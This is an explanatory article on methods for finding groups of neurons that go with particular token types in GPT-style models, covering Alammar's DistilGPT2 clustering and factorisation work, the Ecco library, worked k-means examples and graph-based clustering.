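# Finding groups of neurons that produce particular types of token in GPT-style language models

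## Tokens, neurons and what a neuron adds to the next prediction

A GPT-style language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time. Given a passage, the network computes a probability for every piece in a fixed vocabulary. The software around it then picks one piece, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. The network contains many thousands of small units called neurons, each of which outputs a number at every step. Some neurons tend to output large numbers at the same steps, so researchers have sorted neurons into groups, as Jay Alammar did in 2020 with a small model, DistilGPT2. They have asked which type of text each group goes with, such as numbers, commas or the names of weekdays, and whether the group helps the model write that type of text.

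DistilGPT2 is small enough to examine in detail. The company Hugging Face developed it using knowledge distillation, which means training a small model to match the predictions of a larger one. The larger model was the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 82 million in DistilGPT2. According to its model card, *DistilGPT2* (2020), it has 6 layers and an internal vector of 768 numbers, and runs about twice as fast as the original, with somewhat worse predictions.

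### One step of generation

GPT-style models read and write text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, according to the configuration code of MindNLP, a software library. A number can take up more than one token. In *Ecco*, a paper on an open-source library of the same name for inspecting language models, Alammar (2021) prompted GPT-2 XL for the year of Shakespeare's birth. The model produced two tokens, 15 and 64, because its vocabulary has no single token for 1564. Anyone looking for neurons associated with numbers has to decide how to count such fragments.

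For each token in the passage, the model looks up a vector of 768 numbers and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. The sum is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every later layer adds its output. DistilGPT2 then applies six blocks, each with two layers. The first, an attention layer, computes a vector from the residual stream at the current and earlier positions and adds it to the stream. This moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The second, an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which Alammar calls a feed-forward neural network (FFNN), computes another vector from the current position alone and adds that too. The vector that leaves the last block is therefore the sum of the starting vector and twelve additions, six from attention layers and six from MLP layers.

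To turn this final vector into a prediction, the model first rescales it and then compares it with a list of vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the final vector with a token's own vector (multiply the two number by number and add up the results) is that token's logit, the score it has before scores become probabilities. If z(t) is the logit of token t, its probability is

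p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(s)),

where the sum runs over every token s in the vocabulary. Only differences between logits count here. Adding 5 to every logit leaves every probability where it was, and a token can lose probability although its own logit has not moved, because the logit of some other token has gone up.

### The MLP layer as a sum over neurons

The neurons sit inside the MLP layers. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, write the output of such a layer as a sum with one term for each neuron:

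MLP(h) = Σ aᵢ vᵢ, where aᵢ = σ(kᵢ · h).

Here h is the vector that the layer receives from the residual stream (GPT-2 rescales it first), and i indexes the layer's neurons. Neuron i has two vectors, kᵢ and vᵢ, which are fixed after training and have 768 numbers each in DistilGPT2. The input weights kᵢ determine what the neuron responds to, because the dot product kᵢ · h is large when h points in a similar direction to kᵢ. The nonlinear activation function σ converts this dot product into the activation aᵢ. The layer then multiplies the write vector vᵢ by aᵢ and adds the result to the residual stream.

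A neuron's write vector is the same at every position in the text, but its activation changes. The neuron can therefore only add a lot of that vector, hardly any of it, or a little of its opposite.

The formula leaves out the biases, which are constants that training also sets. *Distributed Specialization* (2025), a study of neurons that affect rare tokens, gives the version with biases. One bias is added to each neuron's input before σ is applied, which shifts the point at which the neuron becomes active. The layer also adds a fixed vector, which belongs to no neuron, to its output at every position.

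GPT-2's activation function, GELU, multiplies its input x by the probability that a random draw from the standard normal distribution falls below x. For x = 2 that probability is about 0.98, so the activation is about 1.95. For x = −1 the probability is about 0.16 and the activation is −0.16; for x = −3 the activation is −0.004. Negative inputs therefore give small negative activations, never below about −0.17, whereas ReLU, an older activation function, returns zero for every negative input. Some methods for grouping neurons don't accept negative numbers, so the Ecco library sets these small values to zero before applying such a method.

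Each MLP layer in DistilGPT2 has 3,072 neurons, four times the width of the residual stream. The six layers have 18,432 neurons in total, which matches Alammar's figure. Each neuron has two vectors of 768 numbers, so one MLP layer holds about 4.7 million weights, compared with roughly 2.4 million in the attention layer next to it. This ratio is the basis for Alammar's remark that the feed-forward part often makes up two-thirds of a block's weights.

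Newer models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen have gated MLP layers. Each neuron has two sets of input weights, takes the dot product of each with h, passes one result through σ and multiplies it by the other. The activation can therefore be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) points out that the two dot products have four possible combinations of signs, and that in some neurons these go with quite different functions. For this reason, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) counts every gated neuron as two units, one for each sign of the activation. The sum over write vectors is the same in gated models as in GPT-2, so most of what follows from it applies to both.

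### How an activation moves a logit

Because a logit is a dot product and the final vector is a sum, each neuron contributes a separate term to the logit. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) introduced the term "sub-update" for the product aᵢvᵢ. The paper compares each write vector with the vectors of all tokens in the vocabulary to rank the tokens from those the neuron promotes most to those it suppresses most.

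A toy model shows the arithmetic. Its residual stream has two numbers instead of 768, and its vocabulary has three tokens: "7", the comma and "the". The vectors that turn the stream into logits are (1, 0) for "7", (0, 1) for the comma and (0.5, 0.5) for "the". Suppose the stream is (1, 1) before the MLP layer. Each token then has a logit of 1 and a probability of one third.

The MLP layer has two neurons, A and B. Neuron A has input weights (1, 1) and write vector (1, −1). Its dot product with the stream is 2, which GELU turns into an activation of 1.95. The neuron therefore adds (1.95, −1.95) to the stream. Neuron B has input weights (1, −2) and write vector (0, 2). Its dot product is −1, its activation is −0.16, and it adds (0, −0.32).

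| Token | Logit before | Change from A | Change from B | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "7" | 1 | +1.95 | 0 | 2.95 | 88% |
| comma | 1 | −1.95 | −0.32 | −1.27 | 1% |
| "the" | 1 | 0 | −0.16 | 0.84 | 11% |

Neuron A causes most of the change, raising the logit of "7" and lowering that of the comma by the same amount. Neuron B's write vector favours the comma, but its activation is negative here, so it lowers the comma's logit slightly. The logit of "the" barely changes, but its probability drops from 33% to 11%, nearly all because the logit of "7" has risen.

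In a real model, the rescaling before the logits depends on the whole final vector, so neurons' contributions do not add up exactly as they do in the table. What a neuron in an early layer adds to the stream also becomes part of the input to every later layer, where it can switch other neurons on or off. A neuron's output goes straight to the logits only in the last MLP layer, which is why *Distributed Specialization* studies that layer. A group's write vectors are therefore not enough to measure its effect on the logits.

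Lowering a logit can matter as much as raising one. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found two neurons in a late layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that suppress the word "fraction". After the words "we could conceivably give", the model gives "fractions" a probability of 0.21. Setting the activations of these two neurons to zero raised this probability to 0.74.

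### The token read and the token produced

At every position, the model reads one token and computes logits for the next. The activations recorded while it reads a token also help produce the next one, so they can be labeled by either token.

When a model continues "4, 5," with "6", the activations that lead to "6" arise at the second comma, the last token the model has read. A neuron that is strongly active at both commas might be labelled a comma neuron, based on the token read, or a number neuron, based on the token produced. The recorded activations alone are not enough to tell which label is right. Both may be, since the neuron's input weights may match a comma in a list of numbers while its write vector raises the logits of digits.

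Software that draws activations over a text has to choose which token to match with each activation, and the choice affects what a reader sees. Ecco's *NMF* documentation page includes the code that draws a group's activity, with a comment describing the activation as a response to an input token but a cause of an output token. When the text is part prompt and part continuation, there is one fewer column of activations than tokens, because the model never reads the last token it writes. Ecco fills the gap by using the last prompt token's column for both that token and the first generated token. The colour on a prompt token therefore shows the activity while the model read it, whereas the colour on a generated token shows the activity one step earlier, when the model was about to produce it. If a group is active whenever the model reads a comma, the commas would be coloured in the prompt,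 but the tokens after the commas would be coloured in the continuation.

Two further points complicate the labels. Within a prompt, the prompt's writer chooses the next token, and the model may have given it a low probability, so the activations do not always favour the token that follows. Attention also lets later positions use what a neuron added at an earlier one, so a neuron in any layer but the last can affect tokens well beyond the next.

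### Why group neurons at all

Many researchers study neurons one by one, which is difficult partly because there are so many. A 200-token passage gives about 3.7 million activations in DistilGPT2. It gives about 61 million in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, which has 307,200 neurons according to *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Many neurons are also polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, although Shabalin and Piotrowski found this to be much less of a problem when they looked only at a neuron's strongest activations.

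Most of these millions of numbers are close to zero. The 2022 paper on feed-forward layers notes that only a few of the sub-updates at one position have high weights. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) tested how much the neurons with small activations matter in newer, gated models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They kept the largest activations, set the rest to zero, and looked for the highest share of zeros at which a model retained 99% of its accuracy on standard tasks. A larger share of values could be set to zero in the neuron activations than in any other vector they tested in the MLP layer, and the share was generally higher in larger models. A single neuron is therefore almost inactive over long stretches of text, and pooling neurons that are active at the same time gives a clearer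 signal.

Redundancy is perhaps the best reason to study neurons in groups, because it can mislead a careful experimenter. Shilov and colleagues identified six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". The six are spread over six layers, which contain 86,016 neurons in total. The researchers set all other MLP neurons in those layers to zero, apart from four that matter on a large share of all text, and then removed the six in every possible combination. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The divergence from the normal prediction averaged 0.06 with all six neurons in place and 4.56 with none. Removing any one of the six left it between 0.06 and 0.07, even though the strongest neuron alone was enough to reduce it from 4.56 to 0.68. Removing the strongest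 neuron and one particular partner raised the divergence to 0.65, and removing a third raised it to 2.20. An experimenter who switched off one of these neurons at a time would have concluded that none of them had anything to do with "an".

Some groups are more sensitive to losing neurons. Another group in the same model copies names from earlier in the text, and removing a single neuron from it raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

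## Groups for numbers, commas and XML tags in DistilGPT2

Alammar's 2020 analysis of DistilGPT2 relied on observation alone, unlike experiments such as the one on "an", which change a model and measure the effect on its predictions. Alammar recorded activations while the model processed and generated short texts, looked for neurons that were active at the same steps, and compared their activity with the tokens.

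Researchers had coloured texts by the activity of single units before. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015), Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei trained recurrent networks on *War and Peace* and the source code of the Linux kernel. Recurrent networks are an older type of language model that carries a memory forward from each character to the next. One memory cell counted line length, starting high and falling with every character until the next line break. Another was active inside quotation marks and kept track of a quotation for about 230 characters, although the training procedure could only detect dependencies up to 100 characters long. In a blog article the same year, Karpathy showed a cell that was active inside web addresses and one that was active between double square brackets. He could interpret the function of only about 5% of the cells. He called some of his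 conclusions "slightly hand-wavy", because such a network spreads its information over many cells.

The idea of looking for groups came from work on images. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) studied GoogLeNet, a network that classifies pictures. A single picture produces tens of thousands of activations, too many for anyone to look through, so they used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to reduce the activations to a few groups. NMF approximates a table by the product of two smaller tables that have no negative entries. Olah and colleagues found that the ban on negative numbers made the approximation less exact, but the groups seemed more meaningful. They also warned that each picture needs its own groups.

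### Clusters in layer 4

Alammar's main example is counting. In Alammar's *Interfaces for Explaining Transformer Language Models* (2020), DistilGPT2 receives the text "1, 2, 3," and continues it with "4, 5, 6". Alammar first checked how early in the model each of these tokens came out on top. This involves converting the residual stream after each layer into logits, as though that layer were the last, and noting the rank of the token that the model goes on to produce. The commas reached the top in earlier layers than the numbers, which needed at least one more layer. The numbers rose to the top at layer 4, so Alammar looked at the neurons there. (The article also has a layer 0, so layer 4 is probably the fifth of the six.)

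Alammar recorded every neuron in layer 4 at the five steps that produced "4", a comma, "5", a comma and "6". A plot of the first 400 neurons is mostly blank. Alammar then sorted the neurons with k-means, a method that puts neurons with similar activations across the steps into the same cluster. The article describes five clusters by colour:

- Green: most active when the model produces a number.
- Red: most active when the model produces a comma.
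- Purple: also follows the numbers, but with more neurons and weaker activations.
- Pink: active for the numbers, rarely for the commas, and more strongly the higher the number.
- Orange: large and mostly silent.

Alammar adds that the largest one or two clusters tend to be sparse. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found that in some early layers of a 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text. The inactive neurons in layer 4 are not necessarily dead in this sense, since five steps of counting give most neurons little to respond to.

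Five steps also provide very little data for grouping neurons. Each neuron is represented by five values, three from steps that produced a number and two from steps that produced a comma. The rise in the pink cluster therefore rests on three values. The number 6 is both larger than 4 and later in the text, so a neuron whose activity grows with position would look the same as one whose activity grows with the size of the number. The article doesn't give the size of any cluster.

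### Two factors for the whole model

Alammar considered activations hard to read even after clustering, so turned to factorisation. Alammar first tried principal component analysis, another way of compressing a table, but its components contain negative values, which are hard to interpret as neuron activity. Alammar then switched to NMF, following Olah and colleagues. NMF produces two small tables. One holds each neuron's weight in each factor, and the other holds each factor's activity at each position in the text. A neuron can have a weight in several factors, whereas k-means puts it in exactly one cluster.

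For this analysis the prompt was "1, 2, 3" without the last comma. DistilGPT2 wrote thirty more tokens and counted correctly up to 18. Alammar factorised the activations of all 18,432 neurons into two factors. One was most active when the model produced a number and the other when it produced a comma. (The number factor might equally be a response to the comma just read.)

The number factor draws on 5,449 neurons, or 30% of the total, and the comma factor on 8,542, or 46%. They have 4,365 neurons in common. Subtraction gives the remaining figures:

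| Neurons | Count | Share of all 18,432 |
|---|---|---|
| In both factors | 4,365 | 24% |
| In the number factor only | 1,084 | 6% |
| In the comma factor only | 4,177 | 23% |
| In neither | 8,806 | 48% |

The number and comma factors together cover 9,626 neurons, 52% of the total. Of the neurons in the number factor, 80% are also in the comma factor, and 51% of the neurons in the comma factor are also in the number factor. The two factors are therefore not separate groups, and switching off every neuron in the number factor would also switch off about half of the comma factor.

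The overlap is also larger than chance would give, since two sets of these sizes drawn at random from all 18,432 neurons would share about 2,525. This is probably because many neurons are active at both kinds of step, while nearly half of the model's neurons are hardly active in this text.

A neuron can belong to both factors and still be clearly more active for one of them. Suppose its activation is 3 whenever the model is about to write a number and 1 whenever it is about to write a comma. If each factor has an activity of 1 at its own steps and 0 at the others, NMF describes this neuron exactly with a weight of 3 in the number factor and 1 in the comma factor. The neuron then counts once towards each total, just like a neuron with equal weights. Alammar gives the totals but not the weights or the cutoff, if there was one, for including a neuron. A small group of neurons might therefore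 have most of the weight in each factor, and these two groups might overlap much less than the full lists do.

The article's display makes the separation between the factors look cleaner than the counts suggest. It colours each token by the more active factor, so the colours alternate along the sequence even where the other factor was only slightly less active.

### More factors, finer groups

The experimenter chooses the number of factors, and a higher number divides the same activations more finely. With five factors for the counting text, three are active on the numbers, one each for the start, middle and end of the sequence. The fourth is active on the commas throughout, and the fifth only on the first token.

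The division into start, middle and end raises the same problem as the pink cluster, because the numbers increase with position and the split could reflect either. Position alone doesn't fully explain it, since the commas are spread over the same stretch of text and a single factor covers them all. Perhaps only the numbers were split because, unlike the commas, they differ from one another.

Alammar describes the first-token factor as common in GPT-2 models and found it in texts that begin with "1", "<" and "Now". These tokens have little in common except their position, so the factor most likely reflects position. It also takes up one of the factors the experimenter requests, so a request for ten leaves nine for the rest of the text.

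A page of XML gave the clearest match between factors and types of token. XML is a markup format in which tags in angle brackets, such as `<title>` and `</title>`, enclose each piece of content. Alammar took the page from the blog article by Karpathy, whose recurrent network had written it in imitation of Wikipedia's files, with an invented timestamp and identification number. Alammar factorised DistilGPT2's response into ten factors and described them as follows:

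- line breaks;
- the names of tags, with higher activity on closing tags;
- the spaces used for indentation;
- the "<" that opens a tag;
- the "</" that opens a closing tag;
- the ">" that ends a tag (two factors);
- the text between tags;
- the first token.

This accounts for nine of the ten factors. Most of the factors correspond to a particular symbol, but the one for text between tags covers varied content. It includes the page's title, "Antichrist", which takes up three tokens, as well as a user name, a date and numbers split into pieces such as "15", "900" and "676". These tokens have little in common except their place in the markup, so this factor cannot simply be a response to particular tokens. There are also two factors for ">", so one type of token can take up more than one factor.

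For ordinary prose, Alammar used a passage of more than 300 tokens from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, and only the neurons of layer 0. The rankings after each layer had suggested that this layer does much of the work of narrowing down the candidates for the next token. The ten factors were:

| What the factor follows | Number of factors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Region of the text | 3 | beginning, middle, end |
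| Pronouns | 1 | "he", "him" |
| Auxiliary verbs | 1 | "would", "will" |
| Linking verbs | 1 | "is", "are", "were" |
| Other verbs | 1 | "introduce", "prove" |
| Nouns and their adjectives | 1 | "fatal rubbish", "vulgar folly" |
| Commas | 1 | |
| First token | 1 | "Now" |

The factor for other verbs is also active on "suffer", the first part of the noun "sufferings". Alammar calls this an understandable misfiring. When the model reads "suffer", it has not yet read "ings", so nothing in the token marks it as part of a noun. Alammar leaves open whether the neurons behind the three regional factors respond directly to the position vectors or to something in the attention layer's output.

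With eighteen factors, some correspond to adverbs and others to fragments of words. With still more, some factors correspond to single words, such as "nothing" and "man". It is therefore unclear whether the factors in layer 0 correspond to grammatical classes or just to a handful of frequent words. In a single passage, a factor for pronouns would look much the same as a factor for only "he" and "him".

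Results from another model suggest caution here. In the 2021 paper on Ecco, Alammar trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict a token's part of speech from the MLP activations of BERT, a model that reads a whole text at once instead of continuing it token by token. The data were 10,000 English tokens, a third of them set aside for testing. As a control, Alammar trained other probes on parts of speech assigned at random, which can be learned only by memorising. In layer 0 the real probes were right 90.5% of the time, but this was only 9.1 percentage points better than the control, so a classifier could reach most of that accuracy just by recognising individual words. In layer 10 the accuracy was slightly lower, at 88.8%, but the gap was 36.4 points. Later layers of BERT therefore provide much better evidence of grammatical information than layer 0 does. DistilGPT2 may differ,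 and the article has no comparable test for it.

These factorisations don't show whether the same neurons would form a group in another text. The comma factor from the counting text spans all six layers, the one from the Dostoevsky text covers only layer 0, and the article doesn't compare their neurons. Olah and colleagues' warning about pictures also applies here, since Alammar computed each set of factors from a single text.

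DistilGPT2 also generated very little of the longer texts. The whole XML page was part of the prompt, and the model added only the last token, "Well", to the Dostoevsky passage. The factors for tags and parts of speech are therefore groups of neurons that were active while the model processed the prompt. Ecco's later project description reports similar groups in BERT, some active at commas and other punctuation and others at pronouns. BERT was not generating a continuation either, so such groups can appear when a model only processes existing text.

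### The Ecco library and the "isolate" action

Ecco, the library behind these figures, runs in Jupyter notebooks, which combine code with its results. In the short example on Ecco's package page, the user loads DistilGPT2 with recording switched on, enters the start of a numbered list of EU countries and generates twenty tokens. One command then factorises the activations into ten factors, and another opens the interactive figure. The page describes the library as an alpha release of a research project, unfit for production use. Ecco can also collect and factorise activations from BERT and RoBERTa, a related model.

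Ecco lets the user analyze one layer, a range of layers or the whole model, and place several texts side by side in one activation matrix. The number of factors cannot exceed the number of positions in the matrix. NMF starts from random values, but Ecco fixes the random seed, so the same activations and settings give the same factors each time. Rerunning the analysis therefore doesn't show whether different starting values would produce different groups.

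The article opens with a figure of this kind for a numbered list of countries. The list begins with Austria and Belgium, and the model continues it with Brazil, Hungary and others. According to Alammar's caption, the analysis reveals four groups of neurons, and "each is associated with generating a certain type of token". The figure numbers the groups from 1 to 4, but they have no names in the figure, the article's text, or the library's documentation and project pages.

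The four factors for the list need not correspond to four types of token, because one type can take up several factors. Numbers took up three in the counting text, and ">" took up two in the XML. The list consists of numbers, full stops and country names, but it isn't safe to assume that each of these has one factor and that the fourth is the first-token factor.

In the opening figure, the reader can "isolate" a factor, as the caption puts it, by moving the mouse over one of the small line graphs beside the text. Each graph shows one factor's activity from the first token to the last. The figure then colours the tokens by that factor's activity, darker where it is higher, and hides the colours of the other factors. This changes only how the text is displayed. Ecco's code passes the browser a list of tokens and a table of factor activities that it has already computed, and the browser draws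 them. The model does not run again, and the neurons' activations and the tokens stay the same. Isolating the number factor therefore does not show what DistilGPT2 would write with only that factor's neurons active.

The article reports no experiment that switches a group off or amplifies it, and some of its wording goes further than this evidence. Alammar describes the number factor as neurons that "light up to produce a number", and presents NMF as a way to see how neurons contributed to each generated token. The recordings show that the factor was active when numbers appeared, but they cannot show that the numbers depended on it, particularly when 80% of its neurons also belong to the comma factor. In the 2021 paper, Alammar presents the same method as showing how groups of neurons respond to input tokens, which fits the Dostoevsky passage better. Alammar also advises researchers there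 to treat such pictures as a starting point for hypotheses that an experiment could disprove. For the counting text, one such hypothesis is that DistilGPT2 would give "4" a much lower probability after "1, 2, 3," if the neurons with the largest weights in the number factor were switched off.

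## Recording activations and sorting neurons into clusters

To repeat Alammar's clustering on other text, a researcher needs a table of activations and a rule for grouping its rows. Each step involves a choice that can change which neurons are grouped together.

### Choosing a text and recording activations

Clustering can only separate neurons that behave differently in the chosen text. A text without weekday names cannot produce a weekday cluster. In a text that only counts upwards, a neuron for numbers in general looks the same as a neuron for numbered lists. To find number neurons, the text therefore needs numbers in lists, prices, dates and ordinary sentences, as well as plenty of tokens that aren't numbers.

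Researchers have used very different amounts of text. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) used about 44,000 tokens to look for neurons that duplicate one another. Shilov and colleagues used 10 million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and pages about mathematics, and still found that their neuron groups depended on the choice of data.

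The researcher then runs the model and saves each neuron's activation at each position, after the activation function. The values before this function would exaggerate differences that barely affect the output. For example, inputs of −1 and −3 are as far apart as inputs of 1 and 3, but after GELU the negative pair differs by only about 0.2, compared with 2.2 for the positive pair. The activation function also acts on each neuron separately. According to *Neurons in Large Language Models*, this encourages features to line up with individual neurons, which is a reason to expect single neurons to be meaningful at this point.

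In gated models, it is safer to save both values that the neuron multiplies, because the product alone does not show which of the sign combinations described by Gerstner and Schütze produced it.

### Building the activation matrix

The saved values form the activation matrix, which has one row for each neuron in all the chosen layers and one column for each token position in all the texts. Ecco builds it from a larger four-dimensional array indexed by text, layer, neuron and position. For DistilGPT2 and 44,000 tokens, the matrix would have about 811 million entries and take up 3.2 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

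A column can also represent a whole word. Dalvi and colleagues did this by keeping only the activations at each word's last token. GPT-2 splits 1564 into "15" and "64", so this rule would keep the column for "64" and discard the one for "15".

If the first column of each text contains much larger values than the rest, it dominates the distances between rows, and the clusters mainly reflect how neurons respond to the start of a text. *Neurons in Large Language Models* left out the special token that begins each text when looking for neurons that detect particular tokens, because many neurons have most of their activity there.

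### Silent neurons and scaling

Some rows show almost no activity. Because GELU usually gives a silent neuron slightly negative values instead of zero, the researcher has to choose a cutoff or first set these values to zero. Silent rows are best left out of the clustering but kept in a separate list. *Neurons in Large Language Models* used more than 20 million tokens to look for inactive neurons and still could not rule out that some of them respond to patterns too rare to appear.

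The next choice is whether to scale the rows. The usual version of k-means compares rows by Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of squared differences). On raw values, this groups neurons partly by strength, so two neurons that are active at the same tokens can be far apart because one has much larger activations. Alammar appears to have clustered raw values, which may be why the green and purple clusters both followed the numbers but differed in intensity.

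Dividing each row by its length (the square root of the sum of its squared values) removes differences in strength. Z-scoring instead subtracts the row's mean and divides by its standard deviation. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) recommends z-scoring before training classifiers on neurons, because the spread of activations differs greatly between layers. The same difference could lead k-means to group neurons by layer.

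Clustering z-scored rows by Euclidean distance groups neurons by correlation, because the squared distance between two such rows with T columns is 2T(1 − r), where r is their Pearson correlation. The value of r is 1 when the two rows rise and fall in exact proportion, and −1 when one rises exactly as the other falls.

Correlation is undefined for a neuron whose activation never changes, whether it is silent or stays at 2 throughout the text, because the formula divides by the standard deviation, which is zero. SciPy, a library for scientific computing, returns "not a number" in this case. It also warns about nearly constant activations, but only if the variation is below about a ten-trillionth of the mean. A silent GELU neuron that wavers between −0.003 and −0.004 would not trigger this warning, and correlation would give its tiny fluctuations the same importance as the changes in a strongly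 active neuron.

### Running k-means on six neurons

An invented example shows how these choices interact. The columns are the tokens that the model produces, in order.

| Neuron | "4" | comma | "5" | comma | "6" | comma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| N2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| N3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| N4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| N5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
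| N6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

N1 and N2 are active for numbers, N3 and N4 for commas, and N5 for both. N6 is silent.

The researcher chooses k, the number of clusters. The algorithm starts with k centres, often rows picked at random, and assigns every neuron to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average of its neurons and assigns the neurons again, until none of them changes cluster. This process reduces the within-cluster sum of squares,

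W = Σ ‖xᵢ − c(i)‖²,

where xᵢ is the row of neuron i, c(i) is the centre of its cluster, and the sum runs over all neurons.

Suppose k = 2 and the starting centres are the two weaker neurons, N2 and N4. The squared distance from N5 to N2 is 12, because their activations differ by 2 on each of three commas. The squared distance from N5 to N4 is 15, so N5 joins the number cluster. If the starting centres are instead the stronger neurons, N1 and N3, the squared distances from N5 are 24 to N1 and 15 to N3, so N5 joins the comma cluster. In both cases N6 joins the comma cluster, and no neuron changes cluster after the centres move.

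The two results have the same sum of squares:

| Start | Cluster | Centre at numbers | Centre at commas | Squared distances to centre | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 and N4 | N1, N2, N5 | 8/3 | 2/3 | 20/3 + 8/3 + 20/3 | 16 |
| N2 and N4 | N3, N4, N6 | 0 | 4/3 | 25/3 + 1/3 + 16/3 | 14 |
| N1 and N3 | N1, N2 | 3 | 0 | 3 + 3 | 6 |
| N1 and N3 | N3, N4, N5, N6 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 7.5 + 1.5 + 7.5 + 7.5 | 24 |

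For example, N1 differs from the centre of its cluster in the first row by 4/3 at three numbers and by 2/3 at three commas, so its squared distance from the centre is 3 × 16/9 + 3 × 4/9 = 20/3. Both sortings have a total of 30, the lowest possible for two clusters. Running k-means from many starting points and keeping the result with the lowest total, which is the usual advice, therefore can't show which of the two to choose.

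N6 has nothing to do with commas, but it joins the comma neurons because their activations are smaller on average and therefore closer to zero. Removing N6, which does nothing in this text, also settles where N5 goes, because the sum is then 22 if N5 is with the number neurons and 20 if it is with the comma neurons.

With k = 3, the best sorting of the raw values has a sum of 15. It puts N1 with N2, N3 with N5, and N4 with N6. N3 and N4 have the same pattern but end up in different clusters because N4's activations are so weak that it is closer to the silent neuron, N6.

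Scaling solves this part of the problem. If the researcher sets N6 aside and divides each remaining row by its length, N1 and N2 become identical, as do N3 and N4. N5 is equally far from both pairs, so with two clusters it could still join either pair. Three clusters correctly separate the number neurons, the comma neurons and N5. Correlation would also separate the two pairs, but it is undefined for N5 because N5's activation never changes.

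The tie arises because N5 is equally active for both types of token, but k-means must put it in exactly one cluster. The output lists N5 as an ordinary member of whichever cluster it joins and doesn't show that another starting point would have put it elsewhere. A real model may have many such neurons, so a cluster may leave out some of the neurons active for its type of token. Factorisation doesn't restrict each neuron to one group.

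Choosing k is partly a matter of judgement. Sajjad and colleagues note that too few clusters put dissimilar neurons together, while too many split up similar ones. Minimising the sum of squares is not enough to choose k, because the lowest possible sum falls as k rises and reaches zero when every neuron has its own cluster. A common rule of thumb is to stop adding clusters where the sum begins to fall more slowly. For the six raw rows, the lowest sums for one to six clusters are 64, 30, 15, 7.5, 1.5 and 0. Each extra cluster at least halves the sum, so there is no clear place to stop.

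### Labelling the clusters

To label a cluster, the researcher averages its rows and looks for the columns with the highest values. In the first sorting of the six neurons, the cluster with N1 and N2 averages 2.67 at numbers and 0.67 at commas, so "numbers" is a reasonable label. In the second sorting, the cluster with N3 and N4 averages 0.5 at numbers and 1.5 at commas, which suggests "commas". N5 is in both clusters but doesn't fit in either, and the averages don't show this.

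Checking each neuron separately does reveal it. One simple check is to subtract the neuron's mean activation at commas from its mean at numbers. This gives 4 for N1, 2 for N2, −3 for N3, −1 for N4, and 0 for N5 and N6. A table of these differences beside the cluster's label shows which members the label describes.

A longer text has too many columns to read one by one. Sajjad and colleagues describe a 2017 study in which Kádár and colleagues collected the 20 five-word passages that activated each neuron most strongly and worked out by hand what the passages had in common. The same method can be applied to a cluster's average activation, but it is slow, and the strongest passages give little information about what the neurons do at more moderate activations.

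### Linking neurons through tokens

Graph methods do not need the number of clusters to be chosen in advance. Nathan Helm-Burger used a graph method on GPT-2 XL in a series of informal progress reports, linking neurons that mattered for the same tokens.

Helm-Burger adapted causal tracing, a method that disturbs part of a prompt, restores some of the model's normal internal values and measures how far the correct answer recovers. The existing code worked on whole layers, and Helm-Burger extended it to single neurons, starting with about 1,200 factual statements. Nobody else had checked the new code at that stage. The tracing produced a list of links between neurons and tokens, with a strength for each link.

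Helm-Burger then converted this list into links between neurons, using a function from a Python library for graphs, NetworkX's *collaboration_weighted_projected_graph*. The weight of the link between neurons u and v is

w(u, v) = Σ 1 / (dₖ − 1),

where the sum runs over every token k that has a link to both neurons, and dₖ is the number of neurons with a link to that token. A token that only two neurons share adds 1 to their link. A token with links to 1,001 neurons adds just 0.001 to each pair, so very common connections count for little. The formula ignores the strengths from the tracing and only considers whether a link exists. Helm-Burger used the strengths again at the end, adding them up to find each cluster's main tokens.

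The Louvain algorithm divides the resulting graph into clusters. Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, designed it to find a division with high modularity:

Q = (1/2m) Σ [Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m],

where the sum covers pairs of nodes in the same cluster. Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between nodes i and j, kᵢ is the total weight of the links at node i, and m is the total weight of all links in the graph. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is the weight to expect if the nodes kept their totals but the links were random. Q is therefore high when links within clusters are stronger than chance would make them.

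Each node starts in its own cluster. The algorithm goes through the nodes one by one and moves each to the neighbouring cluster where it would raise Q the most, if any move would raise Q. When no single move would raise Q, the algorithm merges each cluster into one node and repeats the process on the smaller graph. It determines the number of clusters from the graph.

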